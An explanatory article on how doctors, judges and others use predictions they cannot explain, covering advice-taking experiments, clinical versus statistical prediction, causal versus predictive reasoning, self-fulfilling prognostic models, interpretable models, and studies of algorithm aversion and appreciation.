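# How people use predictions they cannot explain, and what this does to their decisions and reasons

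## What does it mean to use a prediction one cannot explain?

An opaque prediction is one whose user cannot say what it is based on or why it came out as it did. Suppose a hospital's software tells a doctor that a patient has a "31% risk of death within a year" and nothing more. The doctor has just examined the patient and would have put the risk at about 15%. She has to advise him on an operation, and she can adopt the 31%, choose a figure between the two, or keep her own estimate. Judges, lenders and recruiters who work with risk scores are in much the same position. Psychologists, economists, medical researchers and computer scientists have studied how people use such predictions, whether this improves their decisions, and how it affects their reasons for those decisions.

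Reliance is how far a person's final judgement follows the prediction. A person over-relies by following a wrong prediction and under-relies by rejecting a right one. If the doctor sets aside the 31% and acts on her own 15%, she overrides the prediction. She may have good reason to, perhaps because a biopsy result that arrived this morning rules out a cancer that the software still counts. Facts like this, which the person has and the software lacks, are called contextual information. She may also reason from a causal model, which is an account of what causes what and so implies how the outcome would change if someone acted. For example, she may think that this patient's heart is failing because a valve has narrowed, and that replacing the valve could help.

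### Where the opacity comes from

The article *How the machine thinks*, which deals with systems such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps its method to itself. The vendor of the hospital's software might treat the formula as a trade secret, though a contract or a court could require the vendor to disclose it. The second is the user's lack of training. Even if the formula were published in a medical journal, the doctor could not understand it if she had never learned how a regression works, though a statistician could. The third is that some models are too large and complex for anybody to follow. Engineers might inspect every parameter of a machine-learning model that combines thousands of entries from a patient's record and still be unable to trace how the record led to a prediction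 of 31%.

All of these look the same on the doctor's screen, but they call for different remedies. Disclosing a model doesn't make it less complex, and a statistics course wouldn't give her access to a secret one. Whether a prediction is opaque therefore depends partly on who is using it. A model is interpretable for a person who can follow it from inputs to output, but the same model may be opaque to someone else.

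### Predicting, explaining and changing an outcome

Suppose the software's inputs include how often a nurse visits the patient at home. Frail patients get more visits and die sooner, so the number of visits predicts death quite well, but cancelling the visits would not prevent any deaths.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews the standard notation for this difference, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(death | visits) is the probability of death among patients observed to have a given number of visits. P(death | do(visits)) is the probability of death if someone intervenes to set the number of visits. To work out the second probability, one removes every arrow leading into "visits" from the diagram of causes and leaves the rest unchanged. Frailty then no longer influences how many visits a patient gets,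 and if the visits have no effect of their own, the probability of death is the same at any number of visits. The first probability is enough to make a forecast, but someone deciding whether to change something needs the second.

Explaining a prediction can mean explaining why the software produced 31%, by listing the inputs and how they combined, or explaining why this patient is likely to die, by naming the disease. "Eleven nurse visits since March" might correctly explain the software's figure without explaining the patient's risk of death. A doctor who received a complete account of the calculation could still have no idea what to do for the patient.

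The screen also does not show what kind of care the 31% is based on. If the developers fitted the model to patients who had the usual care, the figure forecasts what happens under that care. To advise on the valve operation, the doctor needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it, and estimating the difference requires a clinical trial or a causal assumption. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes Wang and colleagues, who make a similar objection to predictions of what defendants will do before trial. They argue that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone understand it or find better interventions.

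A causal model can be wrong. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The doctor's story about the valve could be wrong in the same way.

### Accuracy, decision quality and quality of reasoning

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, judgements match what turns out to be true. For probabilities, one part of accuracy is calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, about 31 of every 100 patients given a 31% chance of dying within the year should die in that time. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one patient's death or survival cannot confirm or refute the 31%.

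Decision quality is how good a choice is in expectation, given the information available and what is at stake, regardless of the outcome. Suppose a new valve would lower the patient's risk of dying within the year from 31% to 10%, including deaths in surgery, and he wants above all to live longer. If he chooses the operation and dies during surgery, his decision was still good, and refusing would have been the worse choice even if he had then lived to ninety.

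Quality of reasoning is how well a person's reasons for a decision support it and would carry over to new cases. Suppose a doctor admits a breathless man to hospital because she thinks he has heart failure, when he actually has a clot in his lung. Admitting him was right, and anyone who counts only correct admissions will score her as correct. But her reasons were bad, and she will go wrong if she relies on them to choose his drugs or to treat the next patient with a clot.

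A prediction, the decision based on it, and the reasons for that decision can each improve without the others improving. If the operation is the better choice at a risk of either 15% or 31%, replacing an estimate of 15% with a more accurate 31% does not change the decision. A doctor who adopts the 31% figure because the software has a good record has some reason for doing so, but that reason includes nothing about this patient's heart, and people disagree about whether it is enough to act on.

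### The advice experiment

Psychologists measure reliance mostly with an experiment that they call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The participant then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The usual measure is

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the doctor starts at 15%, sees a prediction of 31% and ends at 23%, her weight on advice is (23 − 15) / (31 − 15) = 8/16, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 15% and 1 if she moved all the way to 31%. Experiments that use this measure usually give people the adviser's figure without reasons, so they study unexplained advice even when the adviser is human.

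Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.48 to those described as expert. The true averages may be a little lower, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights were never published.

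If a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and neither set runs systematically high or low, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. When the two are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5, because averaging their estimates cancels part of the error in each. Many researchers read any lower weight as a mistake, but 0.5 is the right benchmark only when the two are equally accurate. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of the person's, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Falling short of the best weight may reduce accuracy only modestly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants who got feedback after every trial missed on average 13% of the possible gain in accuracy.

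*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports an experiment close to the case of the doctor and her 31%. In it, 157 British general practitioners read 20 descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have bowel cancer. For each description, the doctors estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the cancer, then saw the figure from QCancer, an existing risk calculator, and could revise their estimate. About half of the doctors had learned nothing about how the calculator worked or how well it performed. The result is evidence about doctors and predates present AI tools.

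The doctors' mean weight was 0.54, but only 12% of responses lay between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29% of responses the doctor ignored the calculator, and in 27% the doctor adopted its figure outright. As *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts, the psychologists Soll and Larrick had warned that a mean weight can look like a compromise when people are switching between strategies.

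People may give advice little weight because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own estimate seems better founded. Pálfi and colleagues tested a related idea, that people give advice more weight when they know where it comes from and how accurate it has been. The other half of their doctors had read that the calculator was based on the records of 2.5 million patients and gave higher figures to patients with cancer than to patients without it about 90% of the time. The main analysis did not detect any greater movement towards the calculator's figures among these doctors. Neither group learned why a particular patient got a particular figure, so the result does not rule out the first explanation.

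The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can take extreme values when the two are close. A doctor who goes from 30% to 33% after seeing 31% has a weight of 3. Researchers usually count anything above 1 as 1, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts such overshooting at about 6% of cases in the literature. They also count movement away from the advice as 0, which, as Bailey and colleagues point out, biases the average towards finding that people take advice. The formula needs quantities, so it can't be applied to a choice such as whether to operate. Above all, a weight measures only how far someone moved, so judging whether they relied on the advice too much or too little also requires knowing the right answer.

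### Formulas against clinicians

People disputed whether to trust a calculation over an expert before hospitals had computers. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which he compared clinicians, who combined facts in their heads, with statistical formulas, which combined them by a fixed procedure. Both were to use the same information to predict which of a few possible outcomes would occur, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or whether a patient would find relief from shock therapy.

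Recht retells the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 facts, such as whether a man had ever held a job, gave each fact a 0 or a 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable points offended again, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his sum with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the sum. For predictions that a man would violate parole, the figures were 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists and 51% for the sum. The sum did only slightly better, but it had to classify everyone, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

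Later studies found similar results. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons in 2000. By Recht's account, formulas beat clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a second meta-analysis, of 48 predictions, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, the statistical method did better in 52% and the clinician in 10%.

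Recht argues that the rules for comparing forecasts almost determine which method wins. A method that has only certain data must give the same forecast, p, to everyone whose data are identical. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and lower is better. If the event happens to a share q of the group, the group's average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. For example, if 31 of 100 patients with identical records die, a forecast of 31% scores 0.214 and the doctor's 15% scores 0.240. The best forecast is therefore the rate in the group, which one can find by counting, without any idea of what causes the deaths.

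This argument shows what the best possible forecast looks like, but not that a particular formula beats a particular doctor, because someone has to estimate the rate from past patients, who may be few or unlike the present ones. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years. The counts by Grove and colleagues therefore still matter. The argument also does not cover a clinician who knows something outside the data, such as that a man who goes to the cinema every Friday has broken his leg.

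Some psychologists rejected using group statistics to predict what an individual will do. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered objections of this type by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is as worthless as the statistician's table. Hill seems right about doctors who claim to judge from experience. Allport's point still holds for anyone who knows the causes in the case at hand, and how often people do know them is an empirical question.

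In these early comparisons of formulas and clinicians, the formula was easier to follow. Anyone could check Burgess's sum by hand, while clinical judgement, as Meehl understood it, was whatever went on in a specialist's head, and the specialist often could not explain it clearly. But the sum did not explain why a man with few points would offend again or what might stop him. The formula and the clinician also made their predictions separately, so the results do not show what a psychiatrist would have done if given Burgess's number.

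## When is it reasonable to act on a prediction without an explanation?

A parole board could not learn from Burgess's sum how to stop a man from reoffending, but it may not need to know that if it only has to decide whom to release. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds on the way to work and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to know how likely rain is.

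### The threshold rule

Suppose carrying an umbrella is an inconvenience of 1, whether or not it rains, and getting wet is an inconvenience of 5. If the chance of rain is p, going without the umbrella has an expected inconvenience of 5p, so the umbrella is worth taking when 5p is greater than 1, or when the chance of rain is above 20%. The expected inconvenience of going without it is 1.5 at a 30% chance of rain and 0.5 at a 10% chance. More generally, if a precaution has a downside of C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above C / L.

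This calculation doesn't use any information about clouds or air pressure, so a forecast from a system that no one can inspect would work as well as a meteorologist's, provided that it was well calibrated near the threshold. If it rains on only one in ten of the days with a 30% forecast, anyone who follows the forecast pays 1 each time to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Errors far from the threshold do no harm here. If the true chance of rain is 90%, a forecast of 60% leads to the same choice as an accurate one.

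The rule does require some causal knowledge, but about the umbrella. One has to know that umbrellas keep rain off and that carrying one does not bring rain on. Kleinberg and colleagues express this with a derivative, in which π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. This value depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is the value the action adds by changing the outcome, and estimating that requires causal inference. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain, while the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no value apart from any effect on the rain. Many real decisions involve both terms.

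Kleinberg and colleagues' medical example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans insured by Medicare, the public programme. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year endures the pain but gets little of the benefit. They fitted a model with 3,305 variables to the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. They left out deaths in the first month, because the surgery might have caused them. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% did. For the riskiest 1%, the figure is 56% in the article's text and 43.5% in its table.

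They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to eligible patients at average risk. Across Medicare, this avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. It also delayed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit from it, or between three and four people for each futile operation avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a futile operation is compared with a needless wait, and improving the forecast would not settle that.

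### Risk and benefit

If protection prevents only a share r of the loss, the threshold for acting rises to C / (rL). An umbrella that stopped half the rain would be worth carrying only if the probability of rain were above 0.4. An umbrella keeps everybody about equally dry, but a medical treatment can help some patients more than others, so r differs between patients, and a prediction of risk does not include it.

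Suppose a treatment lowers patient A's risk of death from 40% to 38% and patient B's from 15% to 5%, and there is only enough for one of them. A hospital that ranks patients by risk will treat A. This is the wrong choice even if every risk figure is accurate, because treating 100 patients like B prevents ten deaths, while treating 100 like A prevents two.

Ranking by risk works when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by roughly the same proportion. A drug that removed a quarter of the risk would prevent ten deaths among 100 patients like A and about four among 100 like B. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives cholesterol-lowering medication as an example of a treatment from which people at high risk can expect to gain more. But somebody has to establish this from trials or from knowledge of the disease.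 Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that, in their own example, the patients most likely to die might also have been the ones whose joints most needed replacing. They checked physiotherapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain, and found that none varied significantly with predicted risk. These are indirect signs of benefit, so the check is reassuring but not conclusive.

### The patients with asthma

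*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana and colleagues (2015) describes the best-known case of a prediction that fit the data but was dangerous to act on. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their methods produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

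Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals tended to put these patients straight into intensive care, and the treatment more than offset the added danger. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withdrawn the care that made their risk low. In Pearl's notation, the researchers had estimated P(death | asthma) under the usual care, while the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(home)), the risk of death if these patients were sent home.

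The most accurate method in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. They knew about the asthma pattern and could have corrected for it, but they worried that the network might contain other patterns of this kind that no one had noticed. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate formula. Caruana and colleagues later fitted pneumonia data with models that let a doctor see how much each factor raises or lowers the risk. The asthma effect appeared again, and a doctor who saw it could remove it.

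However, the researchers recognised the mistake in the rule only because they knew from medicine that asthma should raise the risk. Without that knowledge, they might have followed the rule and sent the patients home.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the usual checks can miss the kind of harm the pneumonia rule could cause, such as patients with asthma dying at home. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the people who do not benefit and refuses those who would.

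An example with invented numbers shows how the new policy affects the model's apparent performance. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, 60% and 20% survive. The new policy therefore lowers survival in the fast group from 40% to 20%. A standard measure of a model's performance is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. This measure rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 under the new policy, so the model appears to perform better even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die.

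A rise in this measure can mean that a policy did harm or good, depending on what doctors did earlier. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, suppose a hospital now treats only patients with a good outlook. A rise means that this policy did harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but good if it used to treat no one. A useful model can also appear to get worse. If doctors respond to a 31% risk of death by operating, and the operation works, fewer than 31 in 100 such patients will die and the forecast will look too high. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might then stop using it.

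In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survive. But a model also loses calibration when using it improves outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital bases treatment on it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect, so using the model made no difference to anybody's outcome.

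The proofs cover a treatment that patients either get or do not get, a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulated data, so they do not show how often hospitals cause such harm. They give a real example with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating people with a poor outlook. They think the best test is to choose at random which caregivers can see the model's predictions and then compare how the two groups of patients fare. They also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment.

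### Does a good reason have to include an explanation?

A randomised comparison could show, without anyone understanding the model, that patients do better when their doctors see figures like the 31%. Some people think this still wouldn't justify the doctor in using the figure. They think she may act on a prediction only if she is justified in believing it, which requires her to be able to say what it is based on and why it came out as it did. She can't do this with an opaque prediction, so on their view she shouldn't act on it.

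London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, rejects the second premise because ordinary medicine does not meet it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. If justification required an explanation, all those prescriptions would have been unjustified. London adds that medical theories have often recommended treatments that proved useless or harmful when researchers tested them. He would therefore judge a model as we judge a drug, by whether there is good evidence that it performs well at a particular task. Insisting on explanations could leave patients worse off if it means using a less accurate model.

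London's examples make a good case for acting on an opaque model when a trial has shown that patients benefit, or when the decision resembles the one about the umbrella, but a weaker case when the only evidence is a high accuracy score. A doctor in 1950 did not know how aspirin relieved pain, but she did know that it caused the relief. Drug trials show whether a drug causes a benefit by comparing people who get it with people who don't. Researchers who validate a risk model usually check only whether its forecasts came true under the care that patients were already getting, and the pneumonia rule would have passed that check.

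Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a general theory of why opaque predictions can deserve belief. They base it on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Most people could not explain how a thermometer works, but they are justified in believing the temperature it shows. For a medical algorithm, Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence of reliability: developers have verified and validated it, its results hold when assumptions vary, it has a history of success in use, and experts' knowledge went into building and assessing it. A doctor with enough of this evidence is justified in believing the 31%. But Durán and Jongsma think she still has to deliberate before acting on it, because what to do also depends on what the patient wants and what else is at stake.

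It is hard for any reliabilist to say which record counts, because a prediction can be accurate for a whole group but not for a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted 31% risk of death, and 310 die. If 100 of them had a rare valve disease and 60 of those died, the death rate was 60% with the disease and about 28% (250 of 900) without it. The 31% figure would then be badly misleading for a patient with the disease. With enough records, a statistician could look for such subgroups without any theory, but there are endless ways to divide patients up, and most of the divisions contain few cases. In practice, a doctor needs some idea of which differences matter to the outcome, and that is already part of a causal model.

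### When conditions change

A model's track record comes from particular conditions and may not hold in others. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a private company's opaque model, which rated the air as good in places where it was dangerous. Such thick smoke was presumably rare in the company's data, so good performance on ordinary days would have been little reason to trust the model during the fires.

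*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally that two AI systems with different internal models of the world can behave identically in everything an observer has seen, yet choose opposite actions after someone intervenes in their surroundings. The observer can't tell from past behaviour which kind of system it is, though they may be able to rule out some choices. Similarly, two risk models could make the same predictions for every past patient but different predictions about what will happen once the hospital introduces a new drug.

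Knowing the mechanism does not entirely remove the problem. Pharmacologists worked out how aspirin relieves pain in 1971, and doctors continued to give it to children with flu. Around 1980, researchers linked this practice to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had had similar viral illnesses but did not develop it. They had not foreseen the risk from what they knew about pain relief. Still, someone with a causal model can at least ask whether a change affects anything the prediction depends on. Someone with only a track record has to wait for new results, which is reasonable when deciding whether to carry an umbrella but a bad plan when treating patients in intensive care.

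### Using a model that people can follow

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should not put doctors and judges in this position. If an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, the opacity has no benefit and makes mistakes like the asthma rule harder to find. Rudin argues that developers can build an equally accurate interpretable model for many important decisions. She also objects to keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and any other explanation would be wrong for some people.

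*The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes further and questions whether anyone ever needs an opaque model for a high-stakes decision. It adds that most people who use machine learning do not try to build an interpretable one. The field developed around tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm.

How often an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one is an empirical question. A match is most plausible for data with a limited number of meaningful entries, such as a prisoner's record, and harder to establish for images or free text. If the opaque model is more accurate, someone has to weigh the benefit to the people its extra accuracy would help against the harm to the people an undetected error would hurt. High stakes alone do not settle this, because they increase both the benefit and the harm.

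Rudin's argument also applies mainly to people who build and buy models. The doctor treating a patient has only the 31% prediction, and knowing that the hospital should have bought a better model doesn't help her decide whether to ignore it. A court or regulator might also require the hospital to give reasons, but it can be reasonable to believe a prediction even if the hospital can't explain it well enough to meet that requirement. And, as with the nurse visits, the doctor might understand how a model reached its prediction and still not know what would help.

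### Decisions without precedent

In all these cases someone already has a set of options and a forecast that bears on them. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that many of the most important decisions are different. Writing about business strategy, they oppose the view that prediction is central to decisions under uncertainty. They argue that predictions from data extend the past, whereas people who want to create something new need a theory of what would bring it about. The theory suggests experiments, which produce data that did not exist before.

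Their main example is powered flight. In the late nineteenth century, the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. In 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* estimated that developing a flying machine would take one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright had written in a 1900 letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They found that Lilienthal's data overestimated lift, and they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built.

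Felin and Holweg also imagine training a large language model, a system that predicts the next word in a text, on everything written up to 1633. They argue that its output would contradict Galileo's claim that the earth moves around the sun, because most of those texts put the earth at the centre. They accept that prediction works well for routine and repeated decisions.

*Theory-Based Decisions*, the introduction to a journal issue on this school of thought, applies the argument to companies. A firm thinking of buying another could look at how similar purchases turned out, or work out what this purchase would cause and test the steps of that reasoning. The introduction grants that people should update their beliefs when the right data are available, and cites randomised trials of teaching managers and founders to reason in this way. It focuses mainly on cases where the data don't yet exist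 or people dispute them.

The flight example is limited evidence because Felin and Holweg, as they admit, picked a case in which the believers turned out to be right. They also admit that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. Samuel Langley believed in flight too, and he failed in public nine weeks before the Wrights flew. The Wrights' decision also fits the threshold rule. If a season of experiments costs 1 and success would be worth 1,000, the experiments are worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.001, so a person who thought flight very unlikely could still have built the wind tunnel. But Felin and Holweg seem to be right that the Wrights needed a causal theory to come up with the experiment, because a forecast of whether people would fly could not have suggested testing wing shapes.

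Their critics mostly dispute the claim that only people can supply such theories. Hunter (2024), in *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"*, responded to an early draft with an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. When asked whether a table is conscious, the model answered no, but when Hunter first told it to act as a creative scientist seeking theories for unexpected phenomena, it made a speculative case that tables might be. This shows that a language model can generate unorthodox ideas, which is much easier than finding one worth testing. Hunter argues more convincingly that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a system that learns to predict the next suitable action could in principle carry one out. He agrees that a system that cannot act on its surroundings cannot learn anything new about them.

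In a published debate, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience. He argues that chess programs beat people by combining a rough evaluation of positions with an enormous search, and that a similar search through business plans might find good ones that no person had considered. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a clear measure of success from which a machine could learn strategy. Felin answers that anything truly new lies outside the data. He points to language models that researchers in Zurich have trained only on texts from before a cutoff such as 1913, which make it possible to test the thought experiment about 1633. Felin and Holweg's original claims were about the systems of early 2024, and they allowed that later systems might reproduce the human abilities they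 describe.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), offers some evidence on whether prediction fails when ventures are new. The task was to rank 30 American technology projects, still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, by how much they would raise. All the projects had started after the language models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen the results. The models compared every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. The correlation between the predicted and final rankings was 0.74 for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the people. The best model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

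Thirty projects on one website are a small sample, but the result is evidence against the idea that forecasts from past data are useless for new ventures with uncertain outcomes. It does not show that the models could have designed a successful project. For an investor, choosing among the 30 is like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because she needs to predict the outcome, not change it. But the founder of the project ranked last wants to know what to change, and she can't learn that from the ranking.

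## Do people follow predictions they cannot explain?

All the managers and investors who ranked the Kickstarter projects would have done better by copying the best language model's ranking, but people do not always follow a prediction that is better than their own. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people became less willing to use a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than they were. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In the other, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

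### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play a business school admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's eventual percentile among classmates. They learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of students, and that it used the same eight facts. Nobody told them how the model combined the facts, so they could not explain its predictions.

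The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group made predictions for 15 applicants and, after each, saw the model's prediction and the right answer. The second group made predictions and saw only the right answers. The third saw the model's predictions and the right answers but made no predictions, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

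On average, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38. But participants who had seen the model's predictions chose it much less often than those who had not, even if they had watched it do better than they did. Three further studies repeated the comparison. In one, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant's predictions, and seeing the model's mistakes still made them less likely to choose it. In the other two, 410 and 1,036 people recruited online ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but those who had seen its predictions were still less likely to choose it.

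The size of the effect varied. In the larger airline study, some participants expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen its predictions chose it, compared with 55% of those who had seen them, including its mistakes. Judging by the test statistics, the drop was larger in the business school task, where the model's advantage was smaller.

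Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of confidence. In the first study, participants rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 out of 5 if they had not seen its predictions and about 2.6 if they had. Seeing their own larger errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves. Participants had also expected far too much of both the model and themselves. In the larger airline study, those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17 right. The model actually ranked about six right, and participants about two.

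Participants who had seen only the model's errors had a reasonable excuse for rejecting it, since they did not know how large their own errors would be and might have assumed that they could do better. Those who had seen both sets of errors had less excuse, because 83% of them across all the studies had seen the model do better than they did. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. This may be true in general, but the admissions officers got no feedback during the ten paid predictions, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

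### Advice that people think comes from an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave everyone the same advice and varied only its description. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the figure 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The man weighed 164 pounds. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged earlier participants' guesses to get the figure.

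The pattern was the same when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people) and how much someone would like a potential romantic partner (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the experiment on romantic partners. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

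Participants were willing to use the algorithm's prediction even though they learned almost nothing about how it worked, but they used it much less than they should have. In another experiment, researchers told some of the 671 participants that their advice came from one person chosen at random from 314, and told others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The right weight is about 0.5 for one other person's guess and nearly 1 for an average of 314 guesses, because averaging cancels out most of the individual errors. Participants therefore relied on the algorithm more than on the person, but their weight for the algorithm was further below the right one.

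Logg and colleagues did not find this preference in a sample of professionals. They gave four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. One question was about the photograph, and the others asked for forecasts, such as whether Britain would formially begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. Among participants who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

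This is limited evidence about professionals, and the groups differed in more than their jobs. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, but one did so two days before the deadline. People who ignored that advice may have done better than those who followed it.

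### Why the two results differ

The participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw how well the algorithm performed. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's predictions either preferred it to the human alternative or were about evenly split. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, since people showed no overall aversion to an algorithm before they saw it perform, and the aversion appeared after they saw its mistakes.

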